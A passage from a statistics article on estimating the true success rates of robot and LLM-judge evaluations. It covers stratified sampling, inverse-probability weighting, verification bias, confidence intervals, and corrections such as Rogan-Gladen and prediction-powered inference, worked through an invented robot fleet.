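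Bedi kept only episodes flagged as successes, 500 for each task. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had really failed, which gives false-success shares of 47.6% and 31.8%. The shares are high because every episode in this set-up had a disturbance and the loose check had no direct information about where the object ended up, so they should not be read as estimates for working fleets.

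Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes and tested them on 150 other episodes per task. One used 39 statistics of joint speeds, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image.

| Task | False-success share | False successes found from joint data | False successes found from final image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cube transfer | 47.6% | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 31.8% | 65% | 94% |

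On insertion, the joint-data detector also rejected 19% of the true successes, compared with 1% for the image detector. Even these results are optimistic. In cube transfer, some average joint readings for true and false successes differed by only about 0.001 in normalized units, and Bedi added no sensor noise, which would hide a difference that small on a real robot. The controller also steered toward the peg's true position, so its movements carried information that another controller's might not. The image detector could pick out the object by color in a clean simulated picture, which is much easier than judging real assembly videos.

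The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the success rule. Ordinary video is usually enough when an object moves visibly from one place to another. If the gripper or a shelf edge hides the final position, another camera may show it. Checking whether a plug is fully seated or a latch has caught may require force readings or a person who pulls on it. In *SafeStage* (2026), a robot safety benchmark, people judged 240 simulated attempts without seeing the automatic verdict. The paper calls these labels a visual consistency check, not an error-free physical reference, because brief touches and small clearance violations can be hard to see.

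It is still uncertain how much force data would help. Bedi added it and found no measurable improvement, but the test was only in this noiseless simulation. Four of the FailBench sources recorded force or sound, which Navasardyan and colleagues did not use. Physical inspection is more direct, but someone has to do it before the scene is reset, so the auditor must choose the episodes at random in advance.

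### Bias from reviewer error

Suppose the reviewers of the invented fleet wrongly pass 2% of real failures and make no other mistakes. If they reviewed everything, they would give 500 of the 25,000 failures the wrong reference label and count 75,500 successes, so the success rate would be 75.5% instead of 75%.

In a sample of 1,000, the half-point bias is small compared with the standard error of 1.4 points. The two are equal at about 7,000 checks. With 100,000 checks, the 95% interval would run from 75.2% to 75.8% and exclude the true rate. As with the detector's bias, a larger sample does not reduce this bias, because reviewers also pass 2% of the additional failures.

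The detector also looks more accurate than it is when reviewers share some of its mistakes. If the detector also passed the 500 failures, such as pegs that look seated, its measured false-success share falls from 10% to 9.4% (7,500 out of 80,000), and its measured specificity rises from 68% to 69.4%.

Double review helps only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each reviewer independently passes 2% of the 25,000 failures, they will disagree on 980 and both pass just 10. But if the camera angle makes 500 unseated pegs look seated, both reviewers will pass all 500 and agree perfectly. Physical inspection can reveal these errors, but measuring a 2% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point requires inspecting about 200 failures, or roughly 800 episodes if they are drawn at random from this fleet.

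## Drawing a stratified sample and computing error rates

When a review team can check 400 of the 100,000 episodes, the 400 it chooses determine which rates it can estimate and how precisely.

Researchers who check satellite maps have the same problem. Software assigns every pixel a class, such as forest or farmland, and people can compare only a few hundred pixels with better images. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that also works for robot episodes with almost no changes. The procedure depends on the *sampling probability*, the chance that a given item goes to human review. The auditor must know this probability for every item in the sample, and it must be above zero for every item in the population.

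### Listing and drawing the episodes

The auditor starts with a list of all eligible episodes, including aborted attempts and recordings that only partly uploaded. An episode missing from the list has a sampling probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct for its absence. Missing episodes may well be unusual, since a collision that cuts a robot's power can also interrupt the upload.

Suppose the invented fleet made another 3,000 attempts that left no usable recording. Even if the other 100,000 had a success rate of exactly 75%, the rate for all 103,000 could be anywhere from 72.8% to 75.7%. If the missing outcomes can be recovered from operators' notes or the robots' storage, these attempts can form a separate stratum. Otherwise the auditor should report the number of missing outcomes, as Olofsson and colleagues recommend for land that clouds always hide.

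The auditor next divides the list into strata, with each episode in exactly one. The most useful division is by the machine's label, because false successes occur only among episodes labeled as successes, and false failures only among those labeled as failures. The list can be divided further by the machine's confidence, the task and the site, though 400 checks are enough for only a few such divisions. An auditor who doesn't stratify by site can still estimate a site's success rate from the checked episodes that happen to come from it, but less precisely.

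Within each stratum, a random number generator picks the episodes, and saving its seed lets someone else repeat the draw. Hand-picking a "representative" set instead can make the estimates depend on an assumption about the data. Neyman (1934) examined a study in which two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, estimated population growth from 29 of the country's 214 districts. They had chosen districts whose averages on known characteristics matched the national ones, but were dissatisfied with the results. Neyman showed that their way of estimating from such a sample generally relies on a linear relationship between the known characteristic and the unknown one. When he plotted average income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear. A random draw doesn't require this assumption, and it is needed to justify a standard error.

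For each checked episode, the auditor records the stratum, the number of episodes in it and the number drawn. These give the sampling probability.

### Weighting the 400 checks

In the invented audit, reviewers check 200 machine-labelled successes and 200 machine-labelled failures. They find 20 false successes and 30 missed successes. (These counts match the fleet's true rates exactly, to keep the arithmetic simple. A real draw would usually be off by a few episodes.)

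| | Reference: success | Reference: failure | Sampling probability | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine: success | 180 | 20 | 200 / 80,000 = 0.0025 | 400 |
| Machine: failure | 30 | 170 | 200 / 20,000 = 0.01 | 100 |

The weight is one divided by the sampling probability, so the method is called *inverse-probability weighting*. Each checked machine success stands for 400 episodes, and each checked machine failure stands for 100. Multiplying the counts by the weights gives an estimate of the full table:

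| | Reference: success | Reference: failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine: success | 180 × 400 = 72,000 | 20 × 400 = 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Machine: failure | 30 × 100 = 3,000 | 170 × 100 = 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The auditor can now read every rate from this table. Calculating them from the raw counts instead gives wrong answers for all but one of the rates below:

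| Rate | Weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate | 75,000 / 100,000 = 75% | 210 / 400 = 52.5% |
| False-success share | 8,000 / 80,000 = 10% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | 8,000 / 25,000 = 32% | 20 / 190 = 10.5% |
| Sensitivity | 72,000 / 75,000 = 96% | 180 / 210 = 85.7% |
| Specificity | 17,000 / 25,000 = 68% | 170 / 190 = 89.5% |

Machine-labelled failures make up a fifth of the fleet's episodes but half of the sample. The raw counts therefore overrepresent failures that the machine labelled correctly, so the detector appears to miss one failure in ten when it actually misses one in three. The false-success share is unaffected because all 200 episodes used to compute it have the same weight.

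The standard error of the success rate combines the random error of the two strata. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of the fleet, and a fraction *p*ₕ of its *n*ₕ checked episodes are real successes, the estimated variance is

Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / (*n*ₕ − 1)

The machine successes contribute 0.8² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 199 = 0.000289 to the variance, and the machine failures contribute 0.2² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 199 = 0.000026. The sum is 0.000315, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0177, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 71.5% to 78.5%, so the audit shows that the machine-labeled success rate of 80% is too high.

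A simple random sample of 400, analysed without the machine labels, would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The improvement comes from knowing exactly how many episodes the machine put in each group. Tenenbein worked out this use of a cheap, fallible classifier and an expensive, accurate one in 1970. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, applied it to Norwegian labor statistics, with government registers as the fallible classifier and interviews as the accurate one. When the fallible labels cover a very large population and the checks are a simple random sample that the analyst sorts by label afterwards, the variance is approximately

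*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *K*) / *n*

where *K* is the squared correlation between the two classifications. In the invented fleet *K* is 0.48, so the machine labels remove almost half the variance, and 400 checks are worth about 770 that ignore the labels. For a detector no better than chance, *K* is zero and the labels contribute nothing. The formula also means that an auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample can sort it by verdict and weight each group by its known size.

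When sampled items carry large weights, a few of them can strongly affect an estimate. In a worked example by Olofsson and colleagues, a map of ten million pixels shows 200,000 as deforested. Reviewers check 640 pixels and confirm 66 of the 75 they drew from the deforested class. But they also find three deforested pixels among the 490 they drew from land the map calls stable, and each of these represents more than 19,000 pixels. Those three account for a quarter of the estimated 235,000 deforested pixels. This makes the estimated share of real deforestation that the map detected uncertain, at 75% plus or minus 21 percentage points.

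An engineer can reuse the reference labels to test a new version of the detector by running it on the same 400 episodes. The original weights still apply when calculating its error rates, even though the old version's verdicts defined the strata. The test is fair only if nobody used those episodes to train or tune the new version.

### Verification bias

An engineer who wants clean training data might use all 400 checks on machine-labelled successes. Reviewers would find about 40 false successes, and the standard error of the false-success share would be 1.5 points instead of the 2.1 from 200 checks. But because every episode in the sample has the machine label "success", the detector would seem to recognize 100% of real successes and 0% of real failures, whatever its true sensitivity and specificity.

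The checks give no information about the true outcomes of the 20,000 machine-labelled failures. If all of them really failed, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 20,000 out of 28,000, or 71%. If all of them really succeeded, sensitivity is 72,000 out of 92,000, or 78%, and specificity is zero. The fleet's true success rate could be anywhere between 72% and 92%. More checks on the machine successes would not narrow these ranges.

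Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias* when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people and a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, calculations using only the examined patients give a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 47%.

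The correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, starts from the two quantities that this selection does not distort. They are the share of each test group that has the disease and the size of each group. In the robot example, 90% of machine successes and 15% of machine failures are real successes, so

sensitivity = (0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20) = 0.72 / 0.75 = 96%

This is the same calculation as the weighted table, with shares in place of counts.

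Alonzo also applies the correction to a real study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. All had an ultrasound stress test for coronary artery disease, but only 78 went on to the definitive examination. These were 62.5% of the patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the 78, the stress test had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%. The corrected estimates were 24% and 94%.

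The corrected figures may still be wrong, because they assume that the examined patients were typical of all patients with the same test result. A doctor who sends someone with a negative result for an invasive examination probably has another reason for concern, and in that case the 24% is too low. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that selecting patients based on other information about them distorts even the estimated share of each test group that has the disease.

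A robot audit can overestimate the false-success share if reviewers mostly watch episodes that operators complained about. Suppose operators flag 6,000 machine-labelled successes, of which 4,000 are false. Reviewing only those episodes would give a false-success share of 67% when the true share is 10%. The auditor can still use the flags by treating flagged and unflagged episodes as separate strata and sampling at random from each.

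### Dividing the checks between strata

The even split of 200 and 200 is easy to explain, but *proportional allocation* estimates the success rate more precisely. It divides the checks in proportion to the size of each stratum, so 320 go to machine successes and 80 to machine failures. This lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

To find the best split, write the variance as Σ (*W*ₕ*S*ₕ)² / *n*ₕ, where *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in a stratum. For outcomes that are either success or failure, *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). It is largest when half the episodes succeed and zero when they all end the same way. Raising the number of checks in a stratum from *k* to *k* + 1 lowers the variance by

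(*W*ₕ*S*ₕ)² / (*k*(*k* + 1))

*TS-Neyman* (2026) shows that the best whole-number allocation selects the largest of these reductions. An auditor could start with one check per stratum, then give each further check to the stratum where it lowers the variance most. The reductions become roughly equal across strata when *n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ*S*ₕ. Neyman derived this proportional rule, called *Neyman allocation*, in 1934.

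For machine successes, *W*ₕ*S*ₕ is 0.8 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.240. For machine failures, it is 0.2 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.071. The machine successes therefore get 400 × 0.240 / 0.311, or about 308 checks, and the machine failures get about 92. The standard error rounds to 1.56 points under both proportional and Neyman allocation. Allocating checks by stratum size alone is nearly optimal here because outcomes vary by similar amounts in the two strata (*S*ₕ is 0.30 and 0.36).

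According to *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistical office (GUS), the number of checks in a stratum should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of one check. If a machine failure took four times as long to review as a machine success, and so cost four times as much, the best ratio would rise from about 3.4 machine successes checked per machine failure to about 6.7.

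Other rates have different best splits. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for five ways of dividing 400 checks:

| Machine successes / failures checked | Success rate | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | False-success share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 / 200 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 320 / 80 (proportional) | 1.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 308 / 92 (Neyman) | 1.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
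| 351 / 49 (best for false-positive rate) | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 49 / 351 (best for sensitivity) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the number of false successes, which reviewers can find only among machine successes. Sensitivity depends on the number of missed successes, which are all among machine failures. The best split of checks for estimating one rate is exactly the reverse of the best split for the other. If the goal is to estimate only the false-success share, all 400 checks should go to machine successes.

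Proportional allocation is a reasonable compromise here, but it works badly when an important stratum is small. Olofsson and colleagues compared five allocations for a map in which deforested land is 2% of the area. Proportional allocation gave that class 13 of about 640 checks, and the standard error for the share of mapped deforestation that was real was 13 percentage points. An equal split reduced this to 3.6 points but had the largest standard error of the five for the total deforested area. They chose 75 checks for each of the two rare classes and divided the rest in proportion to size. They generally recommend 50 to 100 checks for a rare class.

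Neyman allocation can also go wrong because it requires each stratum's standard deviation, which nobody knows before the review. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than proportional sampling. Suppose the auditor splits the machine successes by the detector's confidence and uses the detector's scores to guess the error rates. The auditor guesses that 0.1% of the confident successes are false, but the true rate is 4%. The guesses for the other two groups are right.

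| Stratum | Episodes | Wrong labels | Proportional | Neyman, true rates | Neyman, detector's scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine success, high confidence | 60,000 | 4% | 240 | 169 | 42 |
| Machine success, low confidence | 20,000 | 28% | 80 | 129 | 199 |
| Machine failure | 20,000 | 15% | 80 | 102 | 159 |
| Standard error of success rate (points) | | | 1.49 | 1.39 | 2.00 |

Neyman allocation is slightly better than proportional allocation when it uses the true rates. If it uses the overconfident scores instead, it takes most of the checks away from the largest stratum and loses nearly all the benefit of stratifying.

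On real data, too, quotas based on automatic scores can raise the error instead of lowering it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested allocation rules on 19 question-answering systems. For each system, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers, and an automatic judge had scored the same answers. Compared with proportional sampling from ten score bands, quotas based on the scores lowered the average squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the rule cut the top band from 25 checks to five because the judge had scored every answer in it as almost certainly supported, but people had found only 77% of those answers supported. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports a similar failure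 on one image-recognition data set, a large gain on another and almost no difference on a third.

A small pilot sample from each stratum gives better estimates of the standard deviations, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) suggests using one for audits of automated moderation. Counting the pilot labels toward the final estimate causes a problem, because the early results then influence both the allocation and the estimate. When Liu and colleagues pooled the labels this way for the question-answering systems, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands, which needs no pilot. That seems the right default for most robot audits, with extra checks for any small stratum whose own error rate matters.

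Every stratum also needs at least two checks, because the variance formula divides by *n*ₕ − 1, but two are far too few to be informative. If 4% of a stratum's labels are wrong, all five labels in a sample of five will be correct about four times out of five. The formula then sets that stratum's contribution to the variance to zero, which makes the overall interval too narrow. Using fewer strata is often the simplest remedy. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 labels, ten score bands in each of four task groups made 40 strata, and 30 of them received only two labels. Five bands per group gave a smaller error.

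### Intervals for shares and ratios

The false-success share comes from a single stratum in which every episode had the same chance of selection, so it is an ordinary proportion. The familiar interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is called the Wald interval. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe are unreliable. For small samples, the paper recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval.

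The Wald interval calculates the standard error from the observed proportion, which can be badly off when there are few errors. The Wilson interval instead tests each possible true rate. It includes a rate if the observed proportion lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from that rate. For an observed proportion *p* and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

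The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. For 20 errors in 200 checks, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the true error rate at which 20 or more errors would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which 20 or fewer would have that chance.

| Errors found | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 in 200 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% |
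| 1 in 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

The choice of interval makes little difference with 200 checks. With 20, the Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is far too low. Clopper–Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but it usually gives a wider interval or needs a larger sample. It suits contracts or safety requirements that call for this guarantee, while Wilson is a sensible choice for routine reporting. The Wilson interval implies that between about 5,300 and 12,000 of the 80,000 machine successes are false.

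None of these formulas applies directly to the false-positive rate or to sensitivity. The 190 real failures in the sample come from two strata with different weights, so a Wilson interval for 20 out of 190 would be centered near 10.5% instead of the weighted rate of 32%. The weighted rate is also a ratio of two estimates.

One approach is to work out how small errors in the two strata affect the ratio. Let *a* be the estimated share of all episodes that are false successes, 0.08, and *d* the share that are correctly labelled failures, 0.17. The false-positive rate is *a*/(*a* + *d*). A small change in *a* alters it by *d*/(*a* + *d*)² = 2.72 times as much, and a small change in *d* alters it by 1.28 times as much in the other direction. The variances of *a* and *d* are the 0.000289 and 0.000026 from the earlier calculation, so the variance of the rate is

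2.72² × 0.000289 + 1.28² × 0.000026 = 0.0022

The standard error is 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 41%. The same 400 checks estimate sensitivity to within about 1.3 points.

The *bootstrap* estimates the interval by simulation. The auditor draws 200 episodes at random from the 200 checked machine successes, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then does the same with the 200 checked machine failures, applies the original weights and recalculates the false-positive rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here runs from about 22% to 40%. The resampling has to stay within strata, as the original draw did.

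*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same kind of ratio in searches for legal evidence. The ratio there is *recall*, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, which corresponds to sensitivity. Webber compared approximate intervals because exact ones can be too complex to compute and tend to contain the true value more often than their stated percentage.

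Both methods for ratios fail if reviewers find no errors in a stratum. Resampling 50 correct labels can only produce 50 correct labels, so the bootstrap treats that stratum's error rate as known to be zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval for no errors in 50 checks extends to 7.1%.

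## Correcting a success rate with measured sensitivity and specificity

The weighted table estimates the success rate of the fleet that reviewers sampled. An auditor may also want the true rate somewhere nobody has reviewed, such as a new site with only machine labels. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula, published for disease screening, converts a machine rate into a true rate using the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

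Let *θ* be the true success rate, *p* the machine success rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The machine's successes consist of the real successes it recognizes and the real failures it mislabels:

*p* = *θ* × *Se* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *θ* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For the invented fleet, this is (0.80 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75, the correct rate.

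The detector would label 32% of attempts successes if every attempt in that fleet failed, and 96% if every attempt succeeded. The machine rate therefore rises by only 64 points as the true rate rises from 0% to 100%. A machine rate of 80% is 48 points above the minimum, so the corrected success rate is 0.48/0.64, or 75%. Statisticians call the denominator *Youden's J*. It equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one.

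The formula adds nothing on the audited fleet. When sensitivity and specificity come from the weighted checks, it always returns the weighted estimate, because all the numbers come from the same table.

The formula can also return impossible values, such as a true rate of −11% for a site with a machine rate of 25%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to correct a classifier's count of similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers, replaced them with zero. For a robot site with thousands of episodes, this would hide evidence that at least one of the error rates must be wrong for that site, since chance can't explain a machine rate seven points below the minimum those error rates allow.

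### Uncertainty in the error rates

Izbicki and colleagues' main criticism is that analysts often treat sensitivity and specificity as known, when they too are estimates from a sample. If the machine rate and the two error rates come from independent samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(*p*) + *θ*² Var(*Se*) + (1 − *θ*)² Var(*Sp*)] / *J*²

Suppose the auditor measured the error rates on a separate set of 200 real successes and 200 real failures. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000002, 0.000108 and 0.000068. Dividing their sum by 0.64² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 70.9% to 79.1%. An auditor who treated the error rates as exact would report an interval from 74.6% to 75.4%. More machine labels would barely change the correct interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400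 human labels.

This approximation assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which can be inaccurate in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly for this reason. The bootstrap is an alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions.

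Dividing by *J*² makes the formula unstable for weak detectors. The table assumes a true success rate of 75%, equal sensitivity and specificity, and the same 400 labels.

| Sensitivity and specificity | *J* | Machine success rate | Standard error of corrected rate (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 65% | 3.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 60% | 6.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 55% | 13.7 |
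| 0.55 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 27.9 |

The best model in FailBench scored a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly tasks. At that level, the correction can add more error than it removes. If the true rate were 60%, the machine rate would be 52%, eight points too low, but the corrected rate would have a standard error of 12.5 points.

The formula would divide by zero at *J* = 0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a detector with this value is as likely to give a positive result for a true case as for a non-case. Its machine rate stays the same whatever the true rate is, so no correction can recover the true rate from it.

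### A judge that never raised an alarm

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes this problem in a working software agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. An automatic gate marked each conversation as a pass or a failure. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

A positive result here is a defect, so the machine rate is zero. The numerator is then specificity minus one, which can't be above zero, so the estimated defect rate is zero or negative for any detector better than chance. But a gate that never raises an alarm has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined.

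In one set of 220 conversations, the language model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate failed none of them. The developers had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so a low quality score could not fail a conversation. Reading some of the passed conversations revealed this, which no statistical correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the true defect rate if a gate reported defects in 10% of cases. With a sensitivity between 0.18 and 0.22 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. This is only an illustration, because they had not measured specificity, and their sensitivity was the share of recurring defect patterns caught, whereas the formula uses the share of individual defective cases caught. The evidence for the 23 defects is also mainly one analyst's review, although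 a single reviewer is more likely to have missed defects than to have invented all 23.

### Carrying error rates to a new site

Suppose the invented fleet's detector reports 60% success at a new site where nobody has reviewed any episodes. If sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.64, or about 44%.

The auditor could instead assume that each type of machine label, success or failure, is as likely to be correct as before. In the original fleet, 90% of the machine's success labels and 15% of its failure labels belonged to real successes. At the new site, where 60% of the machine's labels are successes, this gives an estimated success rate of 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 60%.

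| | Original fleet | New site, same sensitivity and specificity | New site, same error shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine success rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 90% |
| Specificity | 68% | 68% | 85% |
| False-success share | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Real successes among machine failures | 15% | 4% | 15% |
| True success rate | 75% | 44% | 60% |

If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the false-success share changes with the robots' true success rate, so the two assumptions can't both hold when that rate changes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general relation for medical tests.

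Sensitivity and specificity could plausibly stay constant if the new site changes how often robots succeed but not what success and failure look like. The tasks, cameras, objects and mix of failures would all have to be similar. A similar mix of failures is a demanding condition. Guardian, for example, detected 96% of failures in which nothing changed but only 61% of those with the right object in the wrong place or state. If failures were evenly divided between these two kinds, its specificity would be 78.5%. If four in five were of the second kind, the same detector's specificity would be 68%.

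The share of each machine verdict that is wrong can plausibly stay constant if the new data differ only in how many episodes of each verdict they contain. Suppose a site shares the original fleet's conditions but, to save storage, keeps every episode the machine labels as a failure and a random three in eight of those it labels as successes. From 100,000 episodes it would keep 30,000 labeled as successes, of which 27,000 are real successes, and 20,000 labeled as failures, of which 3,000 are really successes. The machine success rate and the true success rate among the stored episodes are both 60%, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator would give 44%.

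Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from borrowing another population's rates:

bias = [*θ* × (change in *Se*) − (1 − *θ*) × (change in *Sp*)] / *J*

Each change is the new site's rate minus the borrowed one, and *J* is calculated from the borrowed rates. In the storage example, sensitivity falls by 0.06 and specificity rises by 0.17, so the bias is (0.60 × −0.06 − 0.40 × 0.17) / 0.64, or −16 points.

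Both assumptions reproduce the new site's machine rate exactly, so the auditor can't tell from machine labels which is right, but a small local review can often settle it. Among 50 randomly chosen machine successes, the auditor should find about 15 false ones if sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, and about five if the error shares are unchanged instead. The 95% Wilson interval is 19% to 44% for 15 in 50 and 4% to 21% for five in 50, so either result would rule out the other assumption's prediction. The count may also fit neither assumption. If the auditor checks local samples of both machine successes and machine failures, they can use the weighted table and don't need either assumption.

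### Real clips and generated clips

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) presents a model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, so that researchers can test policies without running a robot. GPT-5 used 32 frames from each generated attempt to label it a success or failure, but Wu and Gao had checked its labels on a very different kind of video.

To check the judge, Wu and Gao ran the same prompt on 100 videos of real robots that already had human labels, 50 successes and 50 failures. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78 videos, 33 of the successes and 45 of the failures, which gives a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90. The even split does not distort these rates if the videos are otherwise typical, because each rate uses only videos with the same true outcome.

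The sample is small, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, from 0.52 to 0.78 for sensitivity and from 0.79 to 0.96 for specificity. Wu and Gao then scored 455 generated attempts, 65 for each of seven policies. If GPT-5 had passed 30% of them, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 36%, with an approximate 95% interval from 21% to 50%. For a single policy with the same pass rate, the interval would run from 12% to 59%.

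These intervals are also valid only if the judge makes the same mistakes on generated video as on real recordings. It might make different ones, because a generated gripper can blur at the moment of contact or an object can change shape, and neither happens in a real recording. The check included no generated clips, so it didn't test whether this is true.

Wu and Gao report that the judge's success rates on generated video differed from the human-labelled rates on real robots by only 1.7 points on average across the seven policies. This small difference doesn't establish that the judge's error rates carried over to generated video. With a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90, the machine rate equals the true rate only when about 23% of attempts succeed. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the machine rate would be 38%. Either the policies' success rates were all close to 23%,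 or the judge's error rates were different on generated video, or errors in the generated outcomes offset the judge's errors. Human labels for a sample of the generated clips would help separate these explanations.

### Comparisons with prediction-powered inference

When human labels come from the same episodes as the machine labels, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is an alternative. It subtracts the machine labels' average error on the human-checked episodes from the machine-labeled success rate. The PPI++ refinement also adjusts the weight given to the machine labels.

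Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for every imperfect detector that is better than chance. Their variance formulas give these standard errors for a simple random sample of 400 from the invented fleet:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen, with unweighted rates from the sample | 2.25 |
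| Human labels alone | 2.17 |
| PPI | 1.64 |
| PPI++ | 1.56 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimator is slightly worse than ignoring the machine labels. It takes sensitivity and specificity from the sample but discards the sample's success rate. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the weighted table is the best estimator for yes-or-no labels, and PPI++ matches it in large samples.

Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, with 1,000 repetitions of each combination. The 90% intervals from raw machine labels often missed the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator reduced the bias, but noticeable bias remained with 20 labels. Its intervals were so wide that they tended to contain the true rate more than 90% of the time. When sensitivity and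 specificity were both 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

The results were similar on real data, in which people and language models chose the better answer from the same pairs of chatbot answers. Each of the three comparisons had between 414 and 494 human votes, and the researchers used a random tenth of them as the human labels. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but their widths averaged 76 to 96 percentage points. PPI intervals averaged 35 to 44 points, and PPI++ intervals averaged 27 to 30 points with close to the stated coverage. These judges were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, so the difference in width between the methods would be smaller for a good success detector.

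In all these tests, the human labels came from the same population as the machine labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator should have an advantage when the labels come from a different population, because it can reuse them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the estimator to language-model judges. As Fiedler explains, that paper shows the correction can remain valid when the population changes if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is actually correct.

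Fiedler tested what happens when this condition fails by comparing two language models on exam questions with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. About a third of the questions provided the labels used to measure the judge's errors. The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy between the models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with Mistral Large as the judge. The borrowed error rates come from Qwen's answers only.

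| Method | Math: difference in points (95% interval) | Biology: difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
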